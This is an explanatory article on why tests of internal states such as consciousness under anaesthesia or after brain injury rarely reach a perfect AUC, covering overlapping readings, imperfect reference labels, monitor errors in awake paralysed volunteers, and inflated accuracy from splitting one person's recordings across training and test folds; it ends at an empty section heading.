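# Limits of accuracy in tests of conscious and cognitive states

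## What a test of an internal state measures, and how it is scored

An internal state is a condition of a person, animal or machine that an observer cannot inspect directly. Examples include a patient's awareness after a brain injury, a witness's belief in her own testimony and what a laboratory volunteer is seeing. To test for such a state, the tester records something observable, such as a brain signal, a change in sweating or a pattern of behaviour, and infers the internal state from it.

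Many tests of consciousness use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The main medical use of these tests is with survivors of severe brain injury. A patient in a vegetative state, or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, is awake at times but shows no behavioural sign of awareness. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows intermittent signs of awareness that an examiner can nonetheless reproduce, such as following a moving mirror with the eyes.

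Researchers usually score a test of an internal state by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means that the test ranked every case with the state above every case without it, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. A score below 1 may mean that the recordings hold too little information to separate the two groups, that some of the labels used to score the test were wrong, or that the researchers trained or evaluated the test badly. A perfect score also needs explaining, because easy cases or a mistake in dividing the data between training and evaluation can produce one.

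### State, reading and label

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of its unresponsive patients are conscious. The state is whether a given patient is conscious. The hospital records a few minutes of EEG from each patient, and a program reduces the recording to one score, called the reading. To test the program, the hospital must compare its scores with the right answers, so a neurologist examines each patient at the bedside and writes down "conscious" or "unconscious". Her verdict is the label, and her examination is the reference standard.

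The researchers record the EEG reading and the neurologist's label for each patient, but they cannot record awareness itself, however much data they collect. The neurologist cannot observe awareness directly either, so she relies on behaviour, which is also an indirect measure. A conscious patient who is paralysed, deaf or asleep may not show the behaviour she is looking for.

Medicine has a settled vocabulary for evaluating tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, uses "target condition" for what the test should detect and "index test" for the test under evaluation. It defines the reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for a method free of error. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues,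 2025) says that a study of a single test evaluates the agreement between that test and the reference standard. Reading this agreement as accuracy also requires assuming that the reference standard detects the true condition.

The assumption fails for many conditions. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of depression, which clinicians judge from a series of questions and the patient's behaviour. The judgement is highly subjective, and no single test is definitive. Statisticians can treat the true condition as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* describes models in which the latent condition determines the probability of a positive result on every test, including the imperfect reference test. Such models require their own assumptions, including that all the tests respond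 to the same underlying condition.

Labels are more reliable evidence of the underlying state in some tests than in others. An experimenter who chooses a picture to show knows for certain what she showed, and one who instructs a volunteer to lie has good grounds for the label "lying". The label for an unresponsive patient is an expert's opinion, and for machines there is still no agreed reference case.

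### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

To turn scores into decisions, someone must pick a threshold, and the test calls a case positive if its score is at or above that threshold. Sensitivity is the share of cases called positive among those that have the state. Specificity is the share called negative among those that don't, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity.

In an invented example with eight patients, the four classed as conscious by the reference standard have test scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the four classed as unconscious have scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Lowering the threshold one step at a time gives the following rates.

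| Call "conscious" at or above | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false positive rate. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that each point on the curve represents one threshold applied to the same group of patients. The curve of a good test runs close to the top left corner, where sensitivity is high and false positives are few. A test that carries no information gives a straight diagonal from bottom left to top right. The method dates back to the analysis of radar in the 1940s and spread from signal detection to radiology and then to machine learning.

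The area under this curve has a second meaning that makes it easy to compute by hand. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

Here S₊ is the score of a random positive case and S₋ is the score of a random negative case. The half has the same effect as breaking each tie with a coin toss, according to *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020).

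Pairing each of the four conscious patients with each of the four unconscious patients gives 16 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the conscious patient scored higher and as half if the two tied. The conscious patient who scored 3 outranks the unconscious patients who scored 1 and 2, which adds 2. The one who scored 5 outranks three unconscious patients and ties with the fourth, which adds 3.5. Those who scored 6 and 8 outrank all four, which adds 4 each. The total is 13.5 out of 16, an AUC of 0.84. Adding up the area under the points in the table gives the same figure.

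Researchers prefer the AUC to plain accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, largely because accuracy misleads when one group is much bigger than the other. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an invented example in which only 1 percent of cases are positive, so a rule that never calls anything positive is right 99 percent of the time. That rule's AUC would be 0.5, because it gives every case the same score. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, favor the AUC for the same reason and define an optimal AUC, the highest that any scoring rule could reach from a given kind of reading. The optimal AUC is below 1 when readings from the two groups overlap.

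The AUC depends on the neurologist's labels. If the patient labelled unconscious who scored 5 was conscious, and the neurologist missed it, then with the label corrected the test ranks 14 of 15 pairs correctly. Its AUC is 0.93, so the reported 0.84 was too low. If instead the patient who scored 8 was unconscious, and the neurologist mistook a reflex for a response, the corrected AUC is 9.5 out of 15, or 0.63, and the reported figure was far too high. The eight scores can't show which error has occurred. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports that ignoring errors in the reference standard can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate a new test.

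### What an AUC leaves out

A doctor needs a threshold to make a decision about a patient, and the AUC does not provide one. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out that two tests with the same AUC can perform differently at some thresholds. For example, a rival test might give the conscious patients scores of 3, 7, 8 and 9 and the unconscious patients scores of 1, 3, 4 and 5. Like the original test, it ranks 13.5 of 16 pairs correctly. If the hospital accepts no false positives, the rival detects three of the four conscious patients and the original detects only two. If the hospital must detect every conscious patient, the original does better, because it wrongly classifies two unconscious patients as conscious while the rival misclassifies three.

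The AUC also does not depend on the base rate, the share of the tested population that has the state. Baygin and colleagues show this with 100 positive and 100 negative scores. Repeating each negative score 99 times cuts the share of positives from one half to 1 percent, but the AUC stays at 0.866. Average precision, which summarises how often positive calls are correct, drops from 0.884 to 0.354. The scores within each group stay fixed in this example, which rarely happens in practice. A new hospital may receive patients with different injuries, or patients whom other doctors have already screened, and Bossuyt and colleagues warn that sensitivity and specificity then change.

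Some errors also do more harm than others. Calling a conscious patient unconscious may lead a family to withdraw treatment, whereas the opposite mistake may prolong care that helps nobody. In another constructed example, Baygin and colleagues count a missed case as equal to 20 false alarms and compare five thresholds for one set of scores. The total harm ranges from the equivalent of 274 to 473.5 false alarms per thousand cases. It is highest at the threshold chosen to maximise the F1 score, a popular summary of sensitivity and precision. All five thresholds lie on the same ROC curve, so they have the same AUC.

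Some programs report a probability instead of a score, and readers will take "90 percent likely to be conscious" literally. Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so nine in ten patients given a 90 percent probability should turn out to be conscious. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling or squaring the scores of the eight patients above would still give 13.5 out of 16. For a constructed set of 5,000 cases, Baygin and colleagues produced three sets of probabilities, one calibrated, one underconfident and one overconfident. All three had an AUC of 0.825.

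Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, used public hospital records to compare how scores that predict death in hospital performed for African American and Caucasian patients. The AUC was noticeably better for the African American patients, but their probabilities were badly miscalibrated, while those for Caucasian patients showed almost no miscalibration. The data set was too small for conclusions about the wider population, but it shows that a higher AUC and worse probabilities can occur together. Flores and colleagues also object, on more theoretical grounds, that for a calibrated model the AUC amounts to an average of performance over many base rates, with weights determined by the model's own scores. The user does not choose those weights, and they differ from one model to the next.

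An AUC or accuracy reported alone leaves out how many people were tested. Baygin and colleagues calculate that 38 correct answers out of 40, an accuracy of 0.95, are compatible with a true accuracy from about 0.84 to 0.99. Cutting long recordings into segments does not remove this uncertainty. In their example of 10 participants and 700 segments, accuracy is 0.857 across segments but averages only 0.691 per participant, because three people with many segments dominate the total.

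### Training data, test data and folds

Most modern tests of internal states include a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to turn a recording into a score. A classifier that memorised its examples would score perfectly on them and fail on anything new, so researchers have to test it on data that was not used in training. When data is scarce, they use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, called folds, train the classifier on all but one, and test it on the one left out. They repeat this until each fold has served once as test data, and average the results.

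Random folds divide the records by chance. This method suits records that are independent, as when each patient contributes only one. If a patient contributes fifty short stretches of EEG, random folds will almost certainly place some in the training data and others in the test data.

Grouped folds keep related records together. The researcher labels each record with a group, such as the person, recording block, hospital or source it came from, and assigns whole groups to folds, so that no group appears in both the training and test data. *Cross-validation*, a page in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, gives the example of medical data with several samples per patient. Grouping by patient tests whether the classifier works on patients who were not in the training data. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, likewise advises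 keeping all of a patient's samples in the same fold.

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the classifier during training, which usually makes reported accuracy too high. A common cause is splitting one person's records between training and test data. Researchers may also leave duplicate records in the data, use the whole data set to choose the classifier's features, or include a feature that reveals the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included whether the patient took drugs for it. In the journal version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) reported leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University covered 648 papers in 30 fields.

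How to group records when splitting them into training and test data depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan count related records across the two sets as leakage unless the claim concerns data related in the same way. To claim that a classifier can diagnose new patients, a researcher must test it on patients absent from the training data. A researcher building a device for a single user may train and test it on that user's recordings, but must still show that it works in later sessions if the user will need it then.

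## Why overlapping evidence rules out a perfect test

Readings overlap when people who have the state and people who lack it can produce the same reading. Suppose the hospital's EEG program reports only "low", "middle" or "high". Of the conscious patients, 80 percent get a high reading and 20 percent get a middle one. Of the unconscious patients, 80 percent get a low reading and 20 percent get a middle one. A high reading then shows that a patient is conscious and a low reading shows that a patient is unconscious, but a patient with a middle reading could be either.

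No way of scoring these readings gives an AUC of 1. Patients with a middle reading must all get the same score, because their readings are identical. If a researcher picks one conscious and one unconscious patient at random, there is a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) that both have a middle reading. Those pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half, which lowers the AUC by 0.02. The program can rank every other pair correctly, so the highest AUC it can reach is 0.98.

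Any reading that occurs with probability p in one group and q in the other keeps the AUC at least ½pq below 1. Exact ties are rare on a continuous scale, but overlap causes a similar loss. If both groups have readings across some range and we compare a conscious patient with an unconscious one, the higher reading will sometimes belong to the conscious patient and sometimes to the unconscious one. Any rule that ranks patients by their readings will therefore rank some pairs wrongly. An AUC of 1 is possible only if readings from the two states never overlap, except in coincidences that have zero probability.

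### The ceiling from total variation distance

The total variation distance, written d here, measures how far apart two distributions of readings are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. It is half the sum, over all possible readings, of the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities. For the three-value program, d is ½(0.8 + 0 + 0.8) = 0.8. For continuous readings, an integral replaces the sum. The distance also equals the largest difference between the two groups in the share of readings that fall in any one set, and the ceiling on the AUC follows from this.

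A threshold picks out one such set of readings to call positive, so the gap between sensitivity and the false positive rate can't exceed d, whatever the threshold and whatever the scoring rule. On the ROC plot, then, the curve can never rise above the line on which sensitivity equals the false positive rate plus d. That line reaches the top of the plot at a false positive rate of 1 − d. It cuts off a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − d, and the curve cannot enter it. The whole plot has an area of 1, so

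AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2

With d = 0.8 the ceiling is 0.98, which the three-value program reaches exactly.

The same distance also limits balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, to (1 + d)/2, which is 0.90 when d = 0.8. Nielsen (2014) proves the matching result for errors in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*. When the two groups are equally large, the smallest possible error rate is ½(1 − d), or 10 percent in this example. A test with an AUC of 0.98 can therefore be wrong about one person in ten even at its best threshold. If the hospital classifies only patients with high readings as conscious, it misses 20 percent of the conscious patients. If it also classifies those with middle readings as conscious, it misclassifies 20 percent of the unconscious patients.

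### From a reported AUC back to error rates

Readers usually know a test's AUC and want to know how often the test is wrong. The AUC alone gives only a range, which is easiest to derive for a test that uses its readings as well as possible.

Such a test ranks each reading by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading when the state is present divided by its probability when the state is absent. As Tafaghodi Khajavi and Kuh (2016) note in *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds*, a theorem of Neyman and Pearson shows that this rule gives the highest sensitivity for any permitted rate of false positives. The rule also makes the ROC curve concave, so the curve never gets steeper from left to right, because the slope of each stretch equals the likelihood ratio of the readings being added and the rule adds those with the highest ratios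 first.

Let J be the highest value of sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 that any threshold achieves. At that threshold the curve stands J above the diagonal. A concave curve can't dip below the straight lines joining that point to the bottom left and top right corners, and the area under those lines is (1 + J)/2. This sets a minimum for the AUC, and the triangle argument sets a maximum. Solving both for J, with A as the AUC, gives

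1 − √(2(1 − A)) ≤ J ≤ 2A − 1

| AUC | Best sensitivity + specificity − 1 | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

An AUC of 0.98 is thus compatible with an average error of 2 percent or 10 percent across the two groups. At an AUC of 0.75, the best threshold misclassifies between a quarter and just over a third of cases when the groups are the same size.

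Tests at the two ends of the AUC range make different kinds of mistake. Suppose a second program reports only "high" or "low", and reports "high" for 90 percent of conscious patients and 10 percent of unconscious ones. Like the three-value program, it has a total variation distance of 0.8 and a best balanced accuracy of 0.90, but its AUC is only 0.90. The three-value program's middle readings are uncertain but its others are always correct, whereas either reading from the two-value program can be wrong.

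### Other measures of overlap

Researchers often assume that the readings in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread. The overlap then depends only on d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the difference between the two means divided by the shared standard deviation. The highest possible AUC is

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Means one standard deviation apart give an AUC of 0.76, and means two apart give 0.92. To reach 0.99 takes a gap of about 3.3 standard deviations, and 0.999 takes about 4.4. Normal curves have tails that never quite reach zero, so under this assumption the AUC approaches 1 without reaching it.

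Another measure, the Bhattacharyya coefficient ρ, runs the opposite way from total variation distance: it is 0 when distributions never overlap and 1 when they are identical. It is the sum, over all readings, of the square root of the product of the two probabilities. Kang and Hajek (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference*, study how well any algorithm can work out which parts of a network influence which others, and in doing so they prove a general limit:

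AUC ≤ 1 − ρ⁴/6

They show that when the false positive rate f is below ρ², the test must miss at least (ρ − √f)² of the positive cases. This excludes an area of ρ⁴/6 from the ROC plot. They compare their limit with Shapiro's 1999 limit, which has the same form as the total variation ceiling but with √(1 − ρ²) in place of d.

These limits can be loose. The two-value program has ρ = 0.6, so Kang and Hajek's limit is 0.978 and Shapiro's is 0.98, but the best achievable AUC is 0.90. The three-value program has ρ = 0.2, so the limit is 0.9997, but the best achievable AUC is 0.98. The coefficient ρ is useful because it multiplies across independent readings. Two independent readings with ρ = 0.6 have a joint coefficient of 0.36, and five have 0.08. The limit moves closer to 1 with each reading but stays below 1 for any finite number of readings.

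Independent readings can improve a test quickly. If the hospital ran the two-value program three times on each patient, with independent errors, and ranked patients by their number of high readings, the AUC would rise from 0.90 to 0.99. Tafaghodi Khajavi and Kuh find a similar pattern in distinguishing a full statistical model of many variables from a simplified version of it. The gap between the AUC and 1 shrinks exponentially as the number of variables grows.

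### The optimal AUC

Ushio and colleagues give a formula for the optimal AUC that makes no assumption about normal curves. It uses η, the probability that a person has the state given their reading. A reading that settles the matter has an η of 0 or 1. Let θ be the base rate, and let η and η′ belong to two people whom a researcher picks at random from the whole population. Then

optimal AUC = 1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / (2θ(1 − θ))

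where E means the average over all such pairs. The product η(1 − η′) is the chance that the first person has the state and the second does not, and η′(1 − η) is the chance of the reverse. The best rule puts the person with the higher η on top, so it is wrong with the smaller of the two probabilities. Dividing by 2θ(1 − θ), the chance that a random pair contains one person of each kind, turns this into an error rate among the pairs that the AUC counts.

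For the two-value program with a base rate of 0.5, half of all readings are high and imply a 0.9 chance of consciousness, and half are low and imply a 0.1 chance. In half of all pairs, the two people have the same reading, and the smaller product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the other half, their readings differ, and the smaller product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average is 0.05. Dividing this by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 gives 0.10, so the optimal AUC is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. A larger neural network or a million more patients would not raise it, because any program would still receive only the same two readings.

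The condition for a perfect test also follows from the formula. The average can be zero only if every reading, except those with zero probability, makes it certain whether the state is present.

The formula requires the probabilities η, which researchers rarely have. Ushio and colleagues estimate the optimum from "soft labels", which express each case as a probability instead of a yes or no. One of their data sets has 100 human judgements for each item, and they use the share who agreed as the soft label. Such labels may be systematically overconfident or underconfident. Isotonic regression can correct this by finding the never-decreasing curve that best fits the soft labels to ordinary yes-or-no labels.

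They first tested this method on 10,000 artificial cases with a base rate of 0.2 and a known optimal AUC of 0.977. The corrected estimates were close to that value. Without the correction, the errors were about ten times the width of the confidence intervals. The method needs soft labels that put cases in nearly the right order. Estimates stayed accurate when noise reversed up to 2.4 percent of pairs, but at 4.9 percent and above, the confidence intervals did not contain the true value.

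Nobody knows the optimum for real data, so Ushio and colleagues checked the estimates indirectly. They replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, which lowers the optimal AUC by an amount that theory predicts. For example, if a tenth of the labels are random and the base rate stays the same, an optimum of 0.90 falls to 0.86. They penalized an estimator whenever its answer fell outside the range that the theory allows. They applied this check to images, sentence pairs and conference peer reviews, none of which involves hidden mental states. For consciousness, soft labels from a panel of doctors would give the ceiling on a test's agreement with the doctors, whose labels may be wrong.

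### Why readings overlap

Noise causes some of the overlap. Anaesthesia monitors reduce the EEG from a patient's forehead to an index between 0 and 100, with high values for wakefulness and low ones for deep anaesthesia. In *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023) replayed each of their recordings 30 times to one such monitor. The same recording did not always give the same output, mainly because of a cycle inside the device. In *Counting the waves*, a guide for anaesthetists, Schuller and Ly (2025) add that electrical interference from an operating table or the fluttering of a warming blanket can shift the index.

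Different states can also produce the same reading. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, a commentary, points out that a sleeping person and an anaesthetised patient might both have an index of 60, but only the sleeper would wake if cut with a scalpel. Conversely, one state can produce several readings. According to Schuller and Ly, ketamine and nitrous oxide produce EEG patterns unlike those of other anaesthetics at the same level of responsiveness. Some elderly patients never develop the large slow waves typical of anaesthesia. More precise electrodes would not remove this overlap.

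Many states also come in degrees, and the tester has to divide them into two groups. Suppose sedation has ten levels, with equal numbers of patients at each, and a hospital calls levels 1 to 5 "unconscious" and levels 6 to 10 "conscious". Its monitor reports the right level half the time, one level too high a quarter of the time and one too low a quarter of the time. The AUC is 0.99, and all the mistakes come from patients near the dividing line. The AUC rises to 1 if researchers test the monitor only on levels 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, because the two groups' readings never overlap, and falls to 0.94 if they test it only on levels 4 to 7.

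All three tests use the same monitor, so a perfect score may mean only that the researchers left out the difficult patients. Patients can differ by degree without being misclassified, since a monitor that always reported the exact level would sort every patient correctly. But when many patients are close to the cutoff, even a small measurement error puts some of them on the wrong side.

### Awake volunteers with the readings of anaesthetised patients

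Surgeons often need a patient's muscles to be slack, so anaesthetists combine drugs that cause unconsciousness with drugs that cause paralysis. If the drugs for unconsciousness fail, the patient may be awake and unable to show it. Anaesthetists would like a monitor that detects this, and a group of volunteers has taken part in an unusually direct test of whether a monitor does.

In 2015 a team led by Peter Schuller, an anaesthetist at Cairns Hospital in Australia, reported giving ten fully awake volunteers two muscle relaxants, suxamethonium and rocuronium, without anaesthetic. The team kept the relaxant out of one forearm so that the volunteers could communicate throughout. Two versions of the bispectral index monitor, the best-documented device of this type, recorded their EEG.

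The index fell on both monitors, to lows of 44 and 47. Anaesthetists aim for values below 60 during surgery. The index dropped first to around 80 and then, several minutes later, sharply lower. Some volunteers spent several minutes below 60, and the index did not return to its starting level until they could move again. Most readings were higher. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* gives a median low of 66 after suxamethonium and 73 after rocuronium, values that suggest sedation more than surgical anaesthesia.

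Other monitors did worse on the same recordings. When Schuller and colleagues replayed them to the Entropy monitor in 2023, its main index fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) reports that the Conox fell below 60 in 15 of the 19, and that 42 percent of its values during paralysis were below 60. These results all come from the same ten people, so they are good evidence that the problem affects several devices but weaker evidence of how often it would arise in patients.

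Schuller and Ly's explanation is that electrodes on the scalp pick up muscle activity as well as brain activity. In an awake person, the signal from resting facial muscles can be much larger than the brain's, and most of the fast activity in the EEG comes from muscle. The monitors compare the strength of fast and slow activity, and their makers typically set the scale between wakefulness and unconsciousness using people who had not been given muscle relaxants. In those people, muscle activity falls as they lose consciousness, so on the monitor a loss of muscle signal looks like a loss of consciousness.

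The commentary disputes part of this account. A researcher who reverse-engineered the bispectral index found no deliberate use of muscle activity in it, and relaxants hardly change the index in patients who are already anaesthetised. At least six trials that allowed relaxants also found fewer cases of awareness when anaesthetists used the monitor, although two of them compared it with another alarm instead of standard practice. These findings are consistent with overlap. The index can respond to muscle activity even if its designers did not intend it to, and an anaesthetised patient already has little muscle signal for a relaxant to remove. The trials suggest that the index carries useful information about awareness, but a test can do that with an AUC well below 1.

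The AUC of such a monitor depends on how many of the conscious patients in the test are paralysed. Suppose one conscious patient in ten is paralysed and gives readings with the same distribution as those of unconscious patients, and the monitor is otherwise faultless. If we pair each conscious patient with each unconscious one, the monitor ranks 90 percent of the pairs correctly and does no better than chance on the rest, so its AUC is 0.95. The same monitor would have an AUC of 1 if it were tested only on people who had not been given muscle relaxants.

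The volunteers' results show that the groups overlap on the index, which is only a summary of the EEG. Reducing a recording to one number can discard information that separates the groups but cannot add any. The volunteers' raw recordings still looked like those of awake people, apart from the missing muscle and eye signals, so a different summary might separate the groups better.

Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*. They recorded EEG from six volunteers while awake, while awake but paralysed, and while paralysed under deep sedation. They trained classifiers to separate ordinary wakefulness from sedation with paralysis, leaving out one volunteer each time, and then ran them on five-second stretches from all three conditions. Several measures separated the two training conditions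 almost perfectly, including Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how varied the signal is. But the classifier that used Lempel-Ziv complexity labelled every stretch of awake paralysis "unaware".

Alpha power, the strength of the brain's rhythm at around 10 cycles a second, did far better. Using it, the classifier classified 93 percent of the awake-paralysed stretches as aware, though with six volunteers the confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 percent. Paralysis hardly disturbs the alpha rhythm because it lies mostly below the frequencies at which muscle interferes. Halder and colleagues could not verify that the sedated volunteers were unconscious, and they caution that the effect on alpha power differs between anaesthetics. Even so, their results suggest that much of the overlap came from the choice of measure, and that researchers can reduce it by recording or computing something else.

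### What repeated measurement can remove

Repeating a measurement helps when the errors are independent, because high and low errors tend to cancel. It doesn't reduce an error that persists across a person's measurements. An awake patient who has taken a muscle relaxant will give misleading readings for as long as the drug lasts, and averaging an hour of them makes the result more precise without removing the error the drug causes.

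A simple model shows how much this matters. Each reading is the sum of the group's mean, a personal offset that never changes and fresh noise. Suppose the group means differ by 2, the offset and the noise each have a variance of 0.5, and both follow normal curves. The average of n readings then has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/n within each group, and the normal-curve formula becomes

AUC = Φ(2/√(2(0.5 + 0.5/n)))

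| Readings per person | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0.98 |

A second reading gives about half of the possible improvement, and after ten readings very little is left to gain. If all the error were independent, ten readings would give an AUC above 0.99999. Kang and Hajek's multiplication rule for ρ applies only when errors are independent, so anyone who uses it on repeated recordings of the same person will greatly overestimate how much those recordings improve accuracy.

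Exceeding 0.98 in this example requires a reading with different errors. A second instrument helps to the extent that its personal offsets are unrelated to those of the first. Recording each patient before the anaesthetic could also help, because the tester can then subtract any offset that is the same in both states. This would not remove an offset caused by a muscle relaxant given after that recording.

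### A conditional result

If readings from two states overlap, no test based on those readings can have an AUC of 1. This mathematical result does not show that the readings of every internal state must overlap. If every conscious brain produced some pattern that no unconscious brain produced, and an instrument could record it cleanly, then d would be 1 and a perfect test would be possible. Proving that no such pattern exists would require further premises, like those of the computability arguments about machine consciousness.

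Researchers therefore have to show the overlap separately for each kind of reading, as the study of paralysed volunteers did for the bispectral index. A reported AUC below 1 does not prove overlap, because a poor classifier or wrong labels would also lower it.

A reported AUC of 1 does not rule out overlap either, especially in a small study. The three-value program has an optimal AUC of 0.98, but the AUC measured in a study will be 1 unless both groups include a patient with a middle reading. The chance of measuring an AUC of 1 is about one in five with ten conscious and ten unconscious patients, and about 3 in 100,000 with fifty in each group.

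## Diagnosing people from repeated recordings: folds grouped by person

A near-perfect score can also come from the way researchers divide their data. The risk is greatest when a study has few people and many recordings of each, which is common in attempts to diagnose neurological and psychiatric conditions from EEG. Researchers record each person for several minutes and cut the recording into segments of a few seconds, because a neural network needs many examples. They label each segment with the person's diagnosis. If they then assign segments to folds at random, a classifier can score well by recognising the people in its training data, without learning anything about the disease, a problem called identity confounding.

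### Diagnosis by coin flip

Suppose researchers record EEG from 20 healthy people and cut each recording into 100 segments. They toss a coin for each person and label all of that person's segments "ill" for heads and "well" for tails. The labels have nothing to do with anyone's brain, so a fair evaluation should give an accuracy of about 50 percent.

With ten random folds, each fold holds 200 of the 2,000 segments. When the classifier labels a segment from one participant, Anna, about 90 of her other segments are in the training data, all with her label. Her segments resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's, so a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training segments will usually copy Anna's. If it matches segments to the right person 98 percent of the time and to a random other person otherwise, its accuracy is 99 percent, because about half of the other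 people have the same label.

With folds grouped by person, the training data contains none of Anna's segments when the classifier is tested on her. The most similar segments come from someone else, whose coin toss is unrelated to hers. Accuracy is now 50 percent on average, whatever the classifier has learned. A single run could easily give 35 or 65 percent, because the study has only 20 coin tosses, however many segments it has.

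A classifier can recognise people from very little information. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, imagine diagnosing Parkinson's disease from walking speed alone. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten records per person and random folds, the classifier is always right, because it has learned that anyone walking at 0.4 metres per second is healthy. It is right only about half the time on people it was not trained on.

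### How far random folds inflate accuracy

Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on a public data set in which 30 people carried a smartphone while they walked, sat, stood, lay down and went up and down stairs. A classifier identified the activity from 2.56 seconds of motion data. With random folds, its error rate was about 2 percent, whether the researchers used 2 people or all 30. With folds grouped by person, the error rate was 27 percent with 2 people and 9 percent with 30, and it levelled off at about 7 percent when they also used more folds. Everyone did all six activities, so knowing who a person was could not reveal the activity. Random folds lowered the error because the training data included examples of how the person being tested walks and sits.

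The true error rate is unknown for real data, so the team also ran a simulation. Each simulated record combined an effect of the disease, an offset specific to the person and new random noise. The data sets contained between 4 and 32 people, half of them ill, with 100 records each. The team then tested every classifier on ten new simulated people. Folds grouped by person gave error rates close to those for the new people, while random folds gave rates that were far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals are harder to recognise in a larger group.

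Saeb and colleagues found a similar gap in published research. They reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and found that 28 used random folds. Among the 47 papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6 percent with random folds and 13 percent with folds grouped by person. The papers dealt with different conditions, so the folds may not account for all of this difference. Other researchers cited the two sets of papers about equally often.

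### The case against grouping by person

Max Little, a mathematician who reviewed the paper before publication, disagreed with its advice. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains his critique, a commentary by the machine learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux and a reply from Saeb's team. Little accepts that classifiers can learn to recognise people, but he doubts that grouping the folds by person is the right solution.

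He argues that grouping can make accuracy look too low. If only one participant has a particular form of a disease, leaving her out removes the only examples of that form from the training data, and no classifier could then diagnose her correctly. The smartphone results are partly consistent with this. The 27 percent error came from classifiers trained on one person and tested on another, and the error fell sharply as the training data included more people.

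Grouping also leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier could learn signs of ageing and still do well on people left out of its training data, because the patients among them are also older. Little is concerned that readers would trust such a result because the researchers had grouped their folds.

His more technical argument is that grouping folds by person violates the usual assumptions of cross-validation. In data he had worked with, successive records from the same person showed almost no correlation, although people differed greatly from one another. He therefore models the records as independent draws from a mixture of people. Under this model, random folds satisfy the assumptions, while grouping by person gives the training and test data different distributions.

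This argument is sound if future records will come from the same people. But a diagnostic test is for people who were not in the study, and their records come from parts of the mixture that the training data did not sample. Saeb's team replied that random folds and a small study would make it possible to "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length.

They conceded that even grouped folds can be too optimistic. Researchers who try many versions of a classifier and keep the one that does best on the held-out people have used those people to design it. Nested folds avoid this. The researcher holds out one person, chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation among the others, tests the result once on the held-out person, and repeats this for everyone. The inner folds must also be grouped by person.

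*Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (2026) applied nested folds to an internal state, fear of reinjury. The data were 623 hops by 72 people who had had knee surgery, and the labels came from one questionnaire item. The researchers first compared simpler designs, in which one classifier had an accuracy of 0.91 with random folds and 0.66 with one person left out at a time. They had ranked the features once, on pooled data, before splitting them. They maintain that this did not bias the comparison, but if the ranking used the held-out people's labels, even 0.66 may be slightly too high.

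### Measuring the confound

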